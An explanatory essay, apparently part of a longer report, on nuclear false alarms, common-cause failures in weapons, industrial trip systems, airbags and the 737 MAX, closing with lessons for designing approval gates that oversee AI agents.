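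### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, followed a few minutes later by several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the crew could see no missiles in the pictures the satellites also transmitted, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. According to most accounts, the cause was reflected sunlight.

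Podvig considers the danger from the false alarm that Petrov assessed "somewhat exaggerated". In his account, the alarm apparently travelled automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. False alarms reached that level fairly often, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was ready to believe this one. Even if the leaders had believed it, the most serious step they would likely have taken was to issue the preliminary command, after which they would have waited for nuclear explosions. In the standard account, Petrov saved the world. Phillips writes that he decided on his own initiative not to report the warning and was disgraced for it.

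Podvig's argument is strongest on launch procedure, because a launch still required several conditions that a false satellite alarm could not meet. It is weaker on what frightened leaders might have done, because the Soviet record is, by his account, fragmentary and contains almost no documents about accidents. The lack of evidence that anyone considered acting on a false alarm is therefore only a modest reason to believe that no one considered it.

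Petrov later said he had doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more than a few missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. These were sensible Bayesian reasons, but not independent observations. Even the pictures came from the satellites that had raised the alarm. If the software had reported a thousand launches, as NORAD's did in 1979, the number of missiles would have counted in favour of an attack.

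Podvig lists the operators' low trust in their equipment among the factors that reduced the danger. That protection weakens as equipment improves, because an operator who has seen no false alarms in a decade may not hesitate when one occurs.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched there. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received it. According to Barrett, some Russians apparently worried that a single missile could explode high above the country and disable its electronics, which would explain why one rocket attracted so much attention. It is unclear which check ended the alarm, though the rocket was heading for the North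 Pole and no others followed.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for issuing the preliminary command, to consult military leaders. Many accounts therefore treat 1995 as the first time a leader activated one in response to an alarm. Podvig doubts that this happened, because no well-informed source without an interest in the story has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day after the launch. Early press coverage was also unreliable. A Russian agency reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region.

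The dispute affects the 2013 model of mistaken nuclear war, which used 1995 as its only case of leaders declining to launch during a calm period. If Podvig is right, the leaders never faced that choice, and without this case the model's average chance of a launch rises from one in three to one in two. So a less dangerous reading of 1995 raises the model's estimate of the danger, which is a reason to distrust that input.

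### Explosions in the sky

A meteoroid can explode in the atmosphere with as much energy as a nuclear weapon. American military satellites recorded such an airburst over the Pacific on 1 October 1990, while troops were gathering in the Gulf after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Some scientists later pointed out that the same flash over the Middle East might have been mistaken for a nuclear strike.

By one estimate, about eight airbursts a year release at least one kiloton of energy, and about one a year releases at least 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. Peter Brown and colleagues published lower rates in 2002, using satellite records of about 300 airbursts. Their formula gives roughly four a year of at least one kiloton and one every four years of at least 20 kilotons.

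The risk to a gate depends on the size of the area its sensors cover. The Soviet Union occupied about 4.4% of the Earth's surface. On the higher estimate, an airburst of at least 20 kilotons would occur somewhere over the country about once every 23 years, but within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once every 16,000 years.

Meteoroid impacts are unrelated to political crises, so requiring an enabling order greatly reduces the risk that one triggers the system. If leaders switched on a system like Perimeter for a random 0.2% of the time, a 20-kiloton airburst near Moscow would occur while it was on about once every 8 million years. An airburst of that size anywhere over the Soviet Union would do so about once every 11,000 years. On these figures, a terrorist bomb or a fault linked to the crisis itself is a more plausible danger.

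Designers can also choose sensors that distinguish nuclear explosions from meteoroid explosions. A large meteoroid might trigger both light and pressure sensors, so both could be wrong at once. Unlike a meteoroid, a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a characteristic double flash and releases radioactive material. A conjunctive gate that included a radiation detector would therefore reject the meteoroid.

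### One relay station in Colorado

On the night of 24 November 1961, every communication link between SAC and NORAD failed. SAC also lost contact with the early-warning radars meant to detect a Soviet missile attack. Phillips, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan's history *The Limits of Safety* (1993), says officers thought that either an enemy had attacked or several independent routes, including commercial telephone lines, had failed by coincidence.

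There was a third explanation. All the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

Officers who wrongly believe their communication routes are independent can mistake a breakdown for overwhelming evidence of attack. Suppose they believe they have three independent routes, each out of service 0.1% of the time. They would expect all three to be out together for a billionth of the time, or about a thirtieth of a second a year. If the routes in fact share a relay station that fails for an hour once a decade, all three are out together for about 11,000 times as long as the officers expect. They would then overestimate how strongly silence indicates an attack by the same factor.

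SAC ordered bomber crews across the United States to start their engines but not to take off. It then radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, Greenland. The B-52's crew contacted the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. The aircraft was a useful check because its radio did not depend on the Colorado station.

The outline of this story is plausible, but some details are uncertain. Phillips lists the British radar at Fylingdales among the sites SAC lost contact with, although it did not enter service until 1963. He also relays a message from a former technician who remembered that his base first received an order for bombers to fly straight to their targets. Such an order would make the incident much more serious, but the claim rests on one man's memory.

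### When the crisis is the shared cause

Signals can also be wrong together because of the situation in which people receive them. Phillips lists four alarming reports that NORAD's headquarters received on the night of 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. The reports were of unidentified aircraft flying over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and the Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. An American general reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes.

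The aircraft over Turkey were swans. The fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. These causes had little to do with each other, but the crisis probably made each misreading more likely, because it gave observers a reason to look for Soviet moves and to interpret what they saw as an attack.

A crisis can also remove the checks that would expose a mistake. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Overlapping radars that could have revealed the error were not working. The facility that normally warned them of passing satellites was doing other work because of the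 crisis. NORAD learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

That afternoon a new radar station at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, so they trusted it more than they should have. The staff at Moorestown did not correct them, and again the lack of an explosion showed that the alarm was false. A country that plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones land cannot use that check.

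An alert may also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Phillips describes how one side could respond to a false alarm by preparing its forces, the other side could see this and prepare its own, and the first side could then take those preparations as proof that the alarm was real. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction after the 1980 alarms, an official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

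### The submarine B-59

The day before the Moorestown alarm, American warships near Cuba were dropping practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The United States had told the Soviet government that such charges were a signal to surface, but the submarine had been out of contact with Moscow and its crew apparently did not know. The crew were exhausted, the air was hot and foul, and the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

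Podvig notes that Soviet naval crews had custody of their nuclear weapons at sea, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. The crews therefore had no electronic gate to pass before using the weapons.

Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, three officers had to consent, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. Orlov was less definite about whether Arkhipov talked the captain out of it or the captain calmed down on his own. Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft had fired close to it. Other veterans have doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and it is unclear whether any formal rule required all three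 men to agree.

The record consists largely of recollections from decades later, so it cannot establish how close the crew came to firing. It is better established that there were explosions around the hull, that the crew could not reach Moscow, and that they knew the two countries were in a crisis. These signals were all correct, and they were consistent with war having started, although it had not. The American pursuit was a cause of the explosions and also of the lost contact with Moscow, because it kept the submarine too deep to use its radio.

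If consent from three officers was required, it gave less protection than three independent judgements would have, because the officers were in the same submarine, had heard the same explosions and had no separate source of news. Arkhipov's experience may have been decisive, but he was on B-59 only because the brigade's staff happened to sail in it.

### The Bomb Alarm System

During the 1960s the United States had a separate network, the Bomb Alarm System, to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded. The telegraph company Western Union designed it in 1959. Optical sensors stood near American cities and military bases and near the early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. Each was meant to detect a nuclear flash and report it by telephone or telegraph line before the blast destroyed the sensor. The designers tried to prevent lightning, sunlight and electrical surges from triggering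 the sensors.

The displays at command posts used three colours. Green meant that a sensor was working and had detected no nuclear explosion, red meant that it had detected one, and yellow meant that it was broken or out of contact. Yellow was equivalent to "unknown" in the earthquake gate.

In November 1965, a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Phillips reports that all the bomb alarms in the area should have turned yellow, indicating a loss of contact, but circuit errors turned two of them, in different cities, red, indicating explosions. The display therefore looked as it would have during a nuclear attack. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not.

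The blackout directly caused the loss of contact and exposed wiring mistakes that produced the false confirmation. These mistakes could have gone unnoticed for years while the power was on, and testing each sensor's response to a flash would not have found them. Engineers would have had to cut the power and check that the display turned yellow. Phillips's brief account is the weakest part of the record of this case, and it does not explain how officials discovered the error.

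### The bomber that watched Thule

The early-warning radar at Thule was so important that the United States had three ways to tell whether an enemy had destroyed it: direct radio contact with the base, bomb alarms, and a B-52 circling nearby that could relay messages. The National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* confirms that the bomber was secretly monitoring the radar site. If the radio failed, the crew could report whether the base was still there, much as a crew did in 1961.

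The bomber also carried hydrogen bombs. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion.

In Phillips's version of Sagan's analysis, if there had been a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm would have turned red, the base's radio might have gone dead, and the bomber would have stopped transmitting. All three channels would have indicated an attack on Thule. Few officers would have suspected an accident, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flights near the base. Phillips adds that designers could not then guarantee that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would not set off a nuclear explosion.

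The other early-warning radars would still have been working and would have shown no missiles, which would have been a strong reason to doubt that an attack had begun. But Thule was a natural first target, so officers might have taken its destruction as the start of an attack that the other sites had not yet detected.

Wentworth gives a more dramatic account, in which the crash did cause a false report of a nuclear explosion. His late friend Gary Moore, who had worked in the building where the base's submarine cable came ashore, said that the aircraft hit the bomb alarm's cable and that SAC believed for some time that a nuclear weapon had struck Thule.

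This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand recollection, and Moore said he had erased the recordings that might have supported it. He also described the body of an unauthorised passenger, but the official record lists the only man who died as a crew member. A cut cable should have turned the display yellow, although the 1965 blackout suggests it might not have. According to some histories, the Bomb Alarm System closed in 1967, before the crash. Sagan's point does not depend on the story, because it concerns what a nuclear explosion would have done to all three channels.

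The Thule crash illustrates Sagan's wider argument that redundancy can make a system less safe. Backup equipment adds complexity and new ways to fail, and it can hide faults or give operators the confidence to take greater risks. In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan added that people may neglect a check because they expect someone else to do it. A backup is worth having only if it prevents more errors than it introduces. Flying a bomber with hydrogen bombs over the site it monitors introduces a serious danger, which an unarmed aircraft could have avoided. The Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons soon after the crash.

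According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, Sagan also thought that officials were too ready to blame cheap chips and careless technicians for the alarms of 1979 and 1980. In his view, poor design had let small errors spread, and the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Officials did correct some of the design when NORAD changed its messages and test facilities. Redundancy also worked well in 1980, because the direct sensor lines bypassed the equipment that had failed.

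### What survivors can infer

None of these alarms led to a nuclear war. If each of n similar and independent alarms had a chance p of causing one, the chance of no war would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten alarms without a war are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any p up to about 26%.

Adding more harmless alarms to the list would justify a lower limit only if they tested the same decision. None of the 147 display conferences about possible threats reached the president for a decision. Including them would lower the limit to about 2%, but they are almost no evidence of what a president would do with a convincing false alarm. They are good evidence that duty officers can dismiss ordinary ones.

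There is also a problem of selection, because a war would have left fewer people to study the record. Let P be the chance that a false alarm would have caused a nuclear war by now, and s the number of people who would be alive to look back after such a war, as a fraction of the number without one. The chance that a randomly chosen person looking back would find no war is then:

(1 − P) ÷ (1 − P + sP)

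If a war would leave no survivors (s = 0), anyone looking back is certain to see a peaceful record however dangerous the world was, so the record provides no evidence of safety. If everyone would survive (s = 1), the record counts in full. When a dangerous world, where the probability of war P is 50%, is compared with a safer one, where P is 5%, the peaceful record favours the safer world by a factor of 1.9 without any correction for survival. If half the people would survive a war, the factor drops to about 1.5. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Some would also give more initial weight to worlds that contain more people, which cancels the correction exactly.

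Selection distorts evidence about the earlier steps of an accident much less. Survivors can count false alarms, trace their causes and measure how long officers took to resolve them, although the alarms that went furthest are the most likely to be missing from the record. Secrecy also leaves gaps. Podvig thinks the most serious Soviet incidents are probably known, while Phillips suspects that many on both sides remain classified or unreported.

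The number of conditions still unmet is a better guide to an incident's danger than how frightening it sounds. In June 1980, no sensor supported the warning, and the warning had not reached the president. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders in 1983 would still have waited for explosions before launching. On B-59, explosions had already happened and the crew could not reach Moscow, so if Orlov's account is right, the judgement of the officers on board was almost the only remaining safeguard.

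## The record of gates in weapons, industry and transport

A single remaining safeguard also held on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Engineers recovered most of the hardware and could see which conditions the crash had met. Similar records exist for industrial shutdown systems, airbags and aircraft controls, and some of these systems have failed often enough for engineers to count the failures.

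### Goldsboro

The bombs' arming sequence was a conjunctive gate. Someone had to pull out safety pins, pressure switches had to register the fall, a timer had to run, and a switch had to close when the bomb hit the ground. The crew also had to turn a switch in the aircraft from "safe" to "arm".

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises an analysis that engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made the month after the accident. The bombs' safety pins were on cords so that the crew could pull them from the cockpit, but in one bomb the aircraft's twisting fuselage pulled them. The bomb's generator supplied power, its parachute opened, and the rest of the sequence ran much as it would in an attack. The bomb did not explode because the arming switch was still at "safe".

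Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe in the 1961 H-bomb accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one of the four safety mechanisms listed in the memo did not work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two others. Weaver describes the losses slightly differently in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, but also counts only one mechanism left.

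The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and it was not close to detonating. But the impact turned its switch's indicator to "armed" and damaged the contacts. A crash could therefore move the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating. Weaver adds that crews had flown with the switch on because of shorted wires or human error. Sandia's engineers knew of about 30 cases in which such switches had operated inadvertently, but calculating a rate would also require the number of flights. If the switch was wrongly on in one flight in 1,000, the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident like this one was also about one in 1,000, regardless of how many other steps the sequence had.

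Only the switch depended on whether anyone wanted the bomb to explode. The other steps added little protection because they tested whether the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, which is equally true of an attack and a crash. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) makes the general point that an accident may mimic the conditions of a real flight to the target.

### Signals that an accident is unlikely to imitate

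In the late 1960s Sandia formed a safety department, which tested how weapon parts behaved in fires and crashes. Engineers had assumed, for example, that a short circuit to ground would disable a weapon. The tests showed that circuit boards could melt and form unintended connections, and that stray currents or impacts could force switches closed. The department filled a room with burned circuit boards to show to managers and defence officials.

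Sandia's engineers then based weapon safety on three principles. One of them, isolation, means keeping the parts that can cause a detonation away from any energy that could set them off. Designers enclose these parts in strong barriers that block electricity, but must leave a way in for the real arming signal.

Incompatibility means that the arming signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. The way through the barrier is a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens only when it receives a particular complex pattern, called a unique signal. A fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce this signal. Older switches responded to the aircraft's 28-volt supply, which a loose wire could deliver. The weapon does not store the pattern before the crew arms it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in its safe state.

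Inoperability means that the weapon must stop working before its barriers fail. No barrier survives every fire, so designers include a "weak link", an essential part containing a material that melts at a lower temperature than the barriers can withstand. A hot enough fire therefore disables the weapon before opening a path to the detonators. This suits a weapon, which is safe when it does nothing, but would not suit a cooling pump, which must keep running.

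In the terms of the earthquake gate, the unique signal is an enabling condition. Sandia National Laboratories' *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* describes its purpose as an "unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". The signal can't establish that the intent rests on correct information. It would have made the Goldsboro accident much safer, but it wouldn't stop a launch ordered by an officer who had misread a terrorist explosion.

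### One in a million

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, its chance of detonating must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in each accident. An earlier Pentagon study had proposed tolerating a yearly chance of one in 125 for the accidental detonation of an atomic bomb.

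Designers cannot demonstrate such figures by experiment. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a nuclear detonation in a crash is below one in a million would take about three million crashes without one. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. If all 32 had been equally good tests, they would still be compatible with a chance of up to 9% per accident. Some did not test this at all, because the nuclear core was not in the weapon.

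Engineers instead calculate the figure from the subsystems' failure probabilities. Weaver explains that two safety subsystems, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing if their failures are independent, and he treats independence as a fourth principle. Donnell calls for at least three subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. The multiplication has the same weakness as in the earthquake gate. If a single cause could defeat both subsystems in one accident in 10,000, the combined failure probability would be about 100 times the limit.

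Sandia's approach is more convincing than the arithmetic alone because it relies on simple physical properties, such as a melting point, which engineers can measure without predicting each accident. Even so, only half of the weapons in the American stockpile had the new design in 1990, about two decades after engineers proposed it. The Army had resisted an extra switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s because any device that prevents an accidental explosion can also fail and prevent a deliberate one.

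### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the three principles "brilliant". In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she attributes their success to using simple mechanical devices and avoiding software. She fears that designers of newer command systems will give up this simplicity.

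Her main argument is that a system can be unsafe even when every component works perfectly. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, their sensors produced brief, spurious signals, which was normal for the legs. The software, as specified, took the signals to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines, causing it to crash. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash, because the error lay in how designers had combined them.

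In another of her cases, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software selected a live missile in a better position. This rule made sense in combat, but its designers had not considered a flight on which only one missile was harmless.

Leveson's method, STPA, starts from a dangerous command and works back to the circumstances in which the system might issue it. In 2005 analysts used it on the American missile defence system. They described their findings using a fictional version of the system, in which a fire-control computer sends "Fire Enable", a command that prepares a launcher to fire. The computer requires an operator's permission and at least one active radar track before it sends the command.

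A track normally became inactive when the radar had lost it for a certain time, when its predicted impact time had passed, or after an interception. Operators could switch off all of these rules. An old track would then stay active indefinitely, so one of the software's two conditions would always be true, and a mistaken permission would be enough to send the command with no threat present.

Another problem arose because "Fire Enable" and the command that cancels it travelled on different channels. If "Fire Enable" was delayed, the launcher could receive the cancellation first and remain enabled once "Fire Enable" arrived. Numbering the commands, as ACCA does with its authority epoch, would let the launcher reject the older one.

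These cases show that a calculation based only on component failures can miss serious dangers. Leveson calls the assumption that accidents result from component failures obsolete, but that is too strong for the systems in this section, where broken valves and sensors remain common. Her earlier work supports a more moderate view. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), she compares system safety with reliability engineering and asks which industries each one suits. Leveson also developed STPA, so her claim that it outperforms older methods needs independent confirmation.

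### Why plants vote before they shut down

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations use trip systems, which shut down equipment when a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a limit. A false activation is called a spurious trip. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is idle for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour.

Suppose a reactor has three measuring channels, each of which produces a false trip signal once every ten years, and each shutdown lasts two days. If any one channel can trip the reactor, spurious trips cost roughly $700,000 a year. Under two-of-three voting, a spurious trip requires two false signals that overlap or share a cause. If 5% of false signals affect all three channels, spurious trips happen about once every 200 years and cost about $12,000 a year.

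Many reactors use four channels and require two to agree, mainly because staff must sometimes take a channel out of service. Removing one still leaves a two-of-three vote, whereas removing one of three forces a choice between more missed emergencies and more spurious trips, as a dead earthquake sensor does. At the earthquake sensors' error rates, detection with four channels falls only from 99.95% to 99.3% during the work.

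### Faults that only a test reveals

A shutdown valve that stays open for years may rust in place without anyone noticing until an emergency. To find such hidden faults, staff run regular checks called proof tests. They close the valve, or apply a known pressure to a sensor, and check the response.

If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and staff test at intervals of τ, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. The device is then out of order for about this fraction of the time:

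λτ ÷ 2

A valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested yearly has an average 1% chance of being faulty when it is needed (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2). Testing twice a year would halve that chance. But each test interrupts production or temporarily reduces the plant's protection, and a technician who makes the same adjustment error on every valve creates a common-cause failure.

The choice of test determines which faults can be found, as with the miswired bomb alarms of 1965. A test that moves a valve slightly without closing it may show that the valve is not stuck, but it does not show that the valve would stop the flow.

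### How many failures share a cause

The earlier calculations assumed that 5% of sensor errors had a shared cause. The Norwegian researchers Hauge, Hoem and colleagues measured this share for oil and gas safety equipment in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations with roughly 14,000 pieces of equipment, discussed the failures with operating staff, and classified each failure as independent or dependent. The table gives their counts of dangerous faults that automatic checks had missed.

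| Equipment | Number of items | Hidden dangerous faults | Faults in common-cause events | Earlier beta | New suggested beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
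| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

In total, 211 of 795 hidden faults (27%) belonged to common-cause events. The suggested betas are lower than this share because a designer usually needs to know how often one cause disables the particular two or three devices that back each other up. A cause that affects three valves out of forty may not affect those devices.

The new betas are still two to four times the earlier ones, which were based largely on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. If two valves are tested yearly and each develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, the chance that both are faulty at a given moment is about 0.06% with a beta of 5% and 0.13% with a beta of 12%. Hauge and colleagues conclude that previous predictions for such systems may have been too optimistic.

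Installations varied widely around these averages. Some had no common-cause events for certain kinds of equipment, while others had far more than average. A plant that relies on the industry average could therefore set beta too high or too low, and the researchers provide checklists for adjusting it to local conditions such as corrosion, maintenance routines and staff training.

These figures measure faults that would have prevented a shutdown, not how often several sensors raise a false alarm together, which matters most for a weapon or a regional power cut. A rusted valve and a false reading can have quite different causes, so a beta from this table is not a reliable basis for predicting false activations.

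The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a longer record of common-cause events in the US nuclear industry. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) describes data going back to 1980, but its estimates use only data from 2006 to 2020. The database counts a common-cause event only if the components fail or deteriorate at the same plant, in the same system and within a limited time. Probabilistic studies of nuclear plants generally find that such events contribute significantly to the loss of safety functions.

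*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that the number of common-cause failure events fell markedly between 1980 and 1997. This suggests that operators can reduce shared causes, although changes in reporting could explain part of the fall. Two analysts review each event and outside experts check the results, but the classification still depends on engineering judgement because maintenance reports rarely show whether, for example, two pumps that failed in the same month failed for the same reason.

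### The airbag's second sensor

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve. To prevent false activations, many designs use a conjunctive gate, which inflates the airbag only if two conditions are met at the same time. One sensor must detect a crash severe enough to need the airbag, and a separate arming sensor, also called a safing sensor, must detect a sharp deceleration.

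The arming sensor has a low threshold, so almost any real crash will trigger it and the extra condition causes few failures to act. It is meant to block false signals from the main sensor or its electronics during normal driving. If ordinary driving triggers the arming sensor for a total of one second an hour, only about one in 3,600 random electrical faults would occur while it is triggered. The arming sensor gives much less protection against a false signal caused by hitting a kerb, because the same jolt reaches both sensors.

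The separation must also extend through the electronics, because a second sensor is of little use if a fault further along the circuit can send the airbag's firing current by itself. In January 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced the recall of more than two million Toyota, Honda and Chrysler vehicles because a fault in an electronic component could inflate their airbags without a crash. Some had already been recalled for the same problem, and the first repair had not always worked.

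General Motors airbags could inflate only if the ignition was in the "run" position, which is a sensible condition because airbags are rarely needed in a parked car. But in some models a heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key out of that position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags were off in any crash that followed. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The jolt that disabled the airbags could also help cause a crash, so the airbags were more likely to be off when they were needed.

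### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report, traced the error to an earlier repair of the sensor and listed the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. On 10 March 2019 MCAS acted on another false reading, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. On both flights the other sensor was working. Ethiopian investigators blamed an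 electrical fault for the second false reading, whereas their American and French counterparts thought a bird had probably struck the faulty sensor.

Boeing designed an early version of MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a stall need not involve strong g-forces, it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a more powerful action now required fewer conditions.

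Boeing relied on the pilots as the remaining safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the company had assumed pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the control column's stall warning and caused conflicting speed and altitude displays, which distracted the pilots who were meant to stop it.

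On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The safeguard could therefore work, but this is poor evidence that two pilots would manage alone.

In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration required a design that compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It can also act only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overpower it. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but the gate can turn MCAS off in either case because regulators judged that the aircraft could fly safely without it.

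A third sensor would allow a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles during the climb. The computers rejected the correct third sensor and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Comparing sensors would have prevented the 737 MAX accidents, because only one sensor was wrong each time, but it cannot identify an error that two sensors share.

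### Applying the record to AI agents

The direct software counterpart of the unique signal is a single-use code that applies to one exact action. Such a code is much less likely to turn up by accident than a "yes" in a conversation, and a gate on an AI agent that treats any "yes" as approval may accept an answer to a different question. Like the weapon's signal, the code shows that someone approved the action but not that they understood it.

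Operators can also borrow the proof test. A gate that has stopped checking requests looks normal as long as the agent makes only acceptable ones. Harmless test requests that the gate should refuse would reveal this fault, and ones it should allow would reveal a gate stuck shut. MCAS suggests repeating the safety assessment whenever an agent gains the power to take larger or less reversible actions.

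The failure rates do not carry over to AI systems. Valves on different platforms are much alike and wear out gradually, so data from thousands of them can provide a useful average. Software errors are usually systematic, meaning that the same input tends to produce the same mistake. Leveson argues that neither software nor people fail randomly in the way these calculations require. Running three copies of one program and taking a vote would protect against a failed computer but not against an error in the program. Developers may also replace an AI model after a few months, before it has a record comparable to a valve's.

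A trip system detects a short list of dangers, such as high pressure or a gas leak, and its designers can choose a safe response to each. An AI agent, by contrast, may request almost any action its tools allow. Deleting a file can be routine or disastrous, depending on the folder, so a gate for an agent needs far more information about the situation than whether a measurement has passed a limit.

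Software has an advantage over bombs and valves because developers can test a gate thousands of times without destroying anything. About 3,000 test requests without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. But this holds only for requests drawn from the same mix as the tests. Engineers tested the Mars lander's legs and software separately, and could have run each test 3,000 times without discovering what happened when the two worked together.

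Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, because she thinks nobody can provide adequate assurance that it will behave as intended. Making models more capable does not by itself provide that assurance. Her objection applies less strongly to the gate than to the agent. Sandia's engineers could not predict what would happen to a bomb in every crash, but they could put a simple switch in front of the detonators and test the switch. Developers can likewise build a gate from ordinary, limited software even if they cannot predict what the agent behind it will do. They lose that advantage if they use a second AI model to judge whether the gate's conditions hold.

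## Experiments on whether separate checkers make separate errors

Copies of one program share every mistake in it, so engineers have tried having programmers write separate versions from the same specification without communicating. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and compares their results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that turned signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. This is a conjunctive gate, because a train may proceed only if both programs allow it. How much safety the second program adds depends on how often both are wrong on the same input.

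### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each program was an authorisation gate that read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, and unlocked the launch button for an anti-missile interceptor only if every relevant combination of conditions held.

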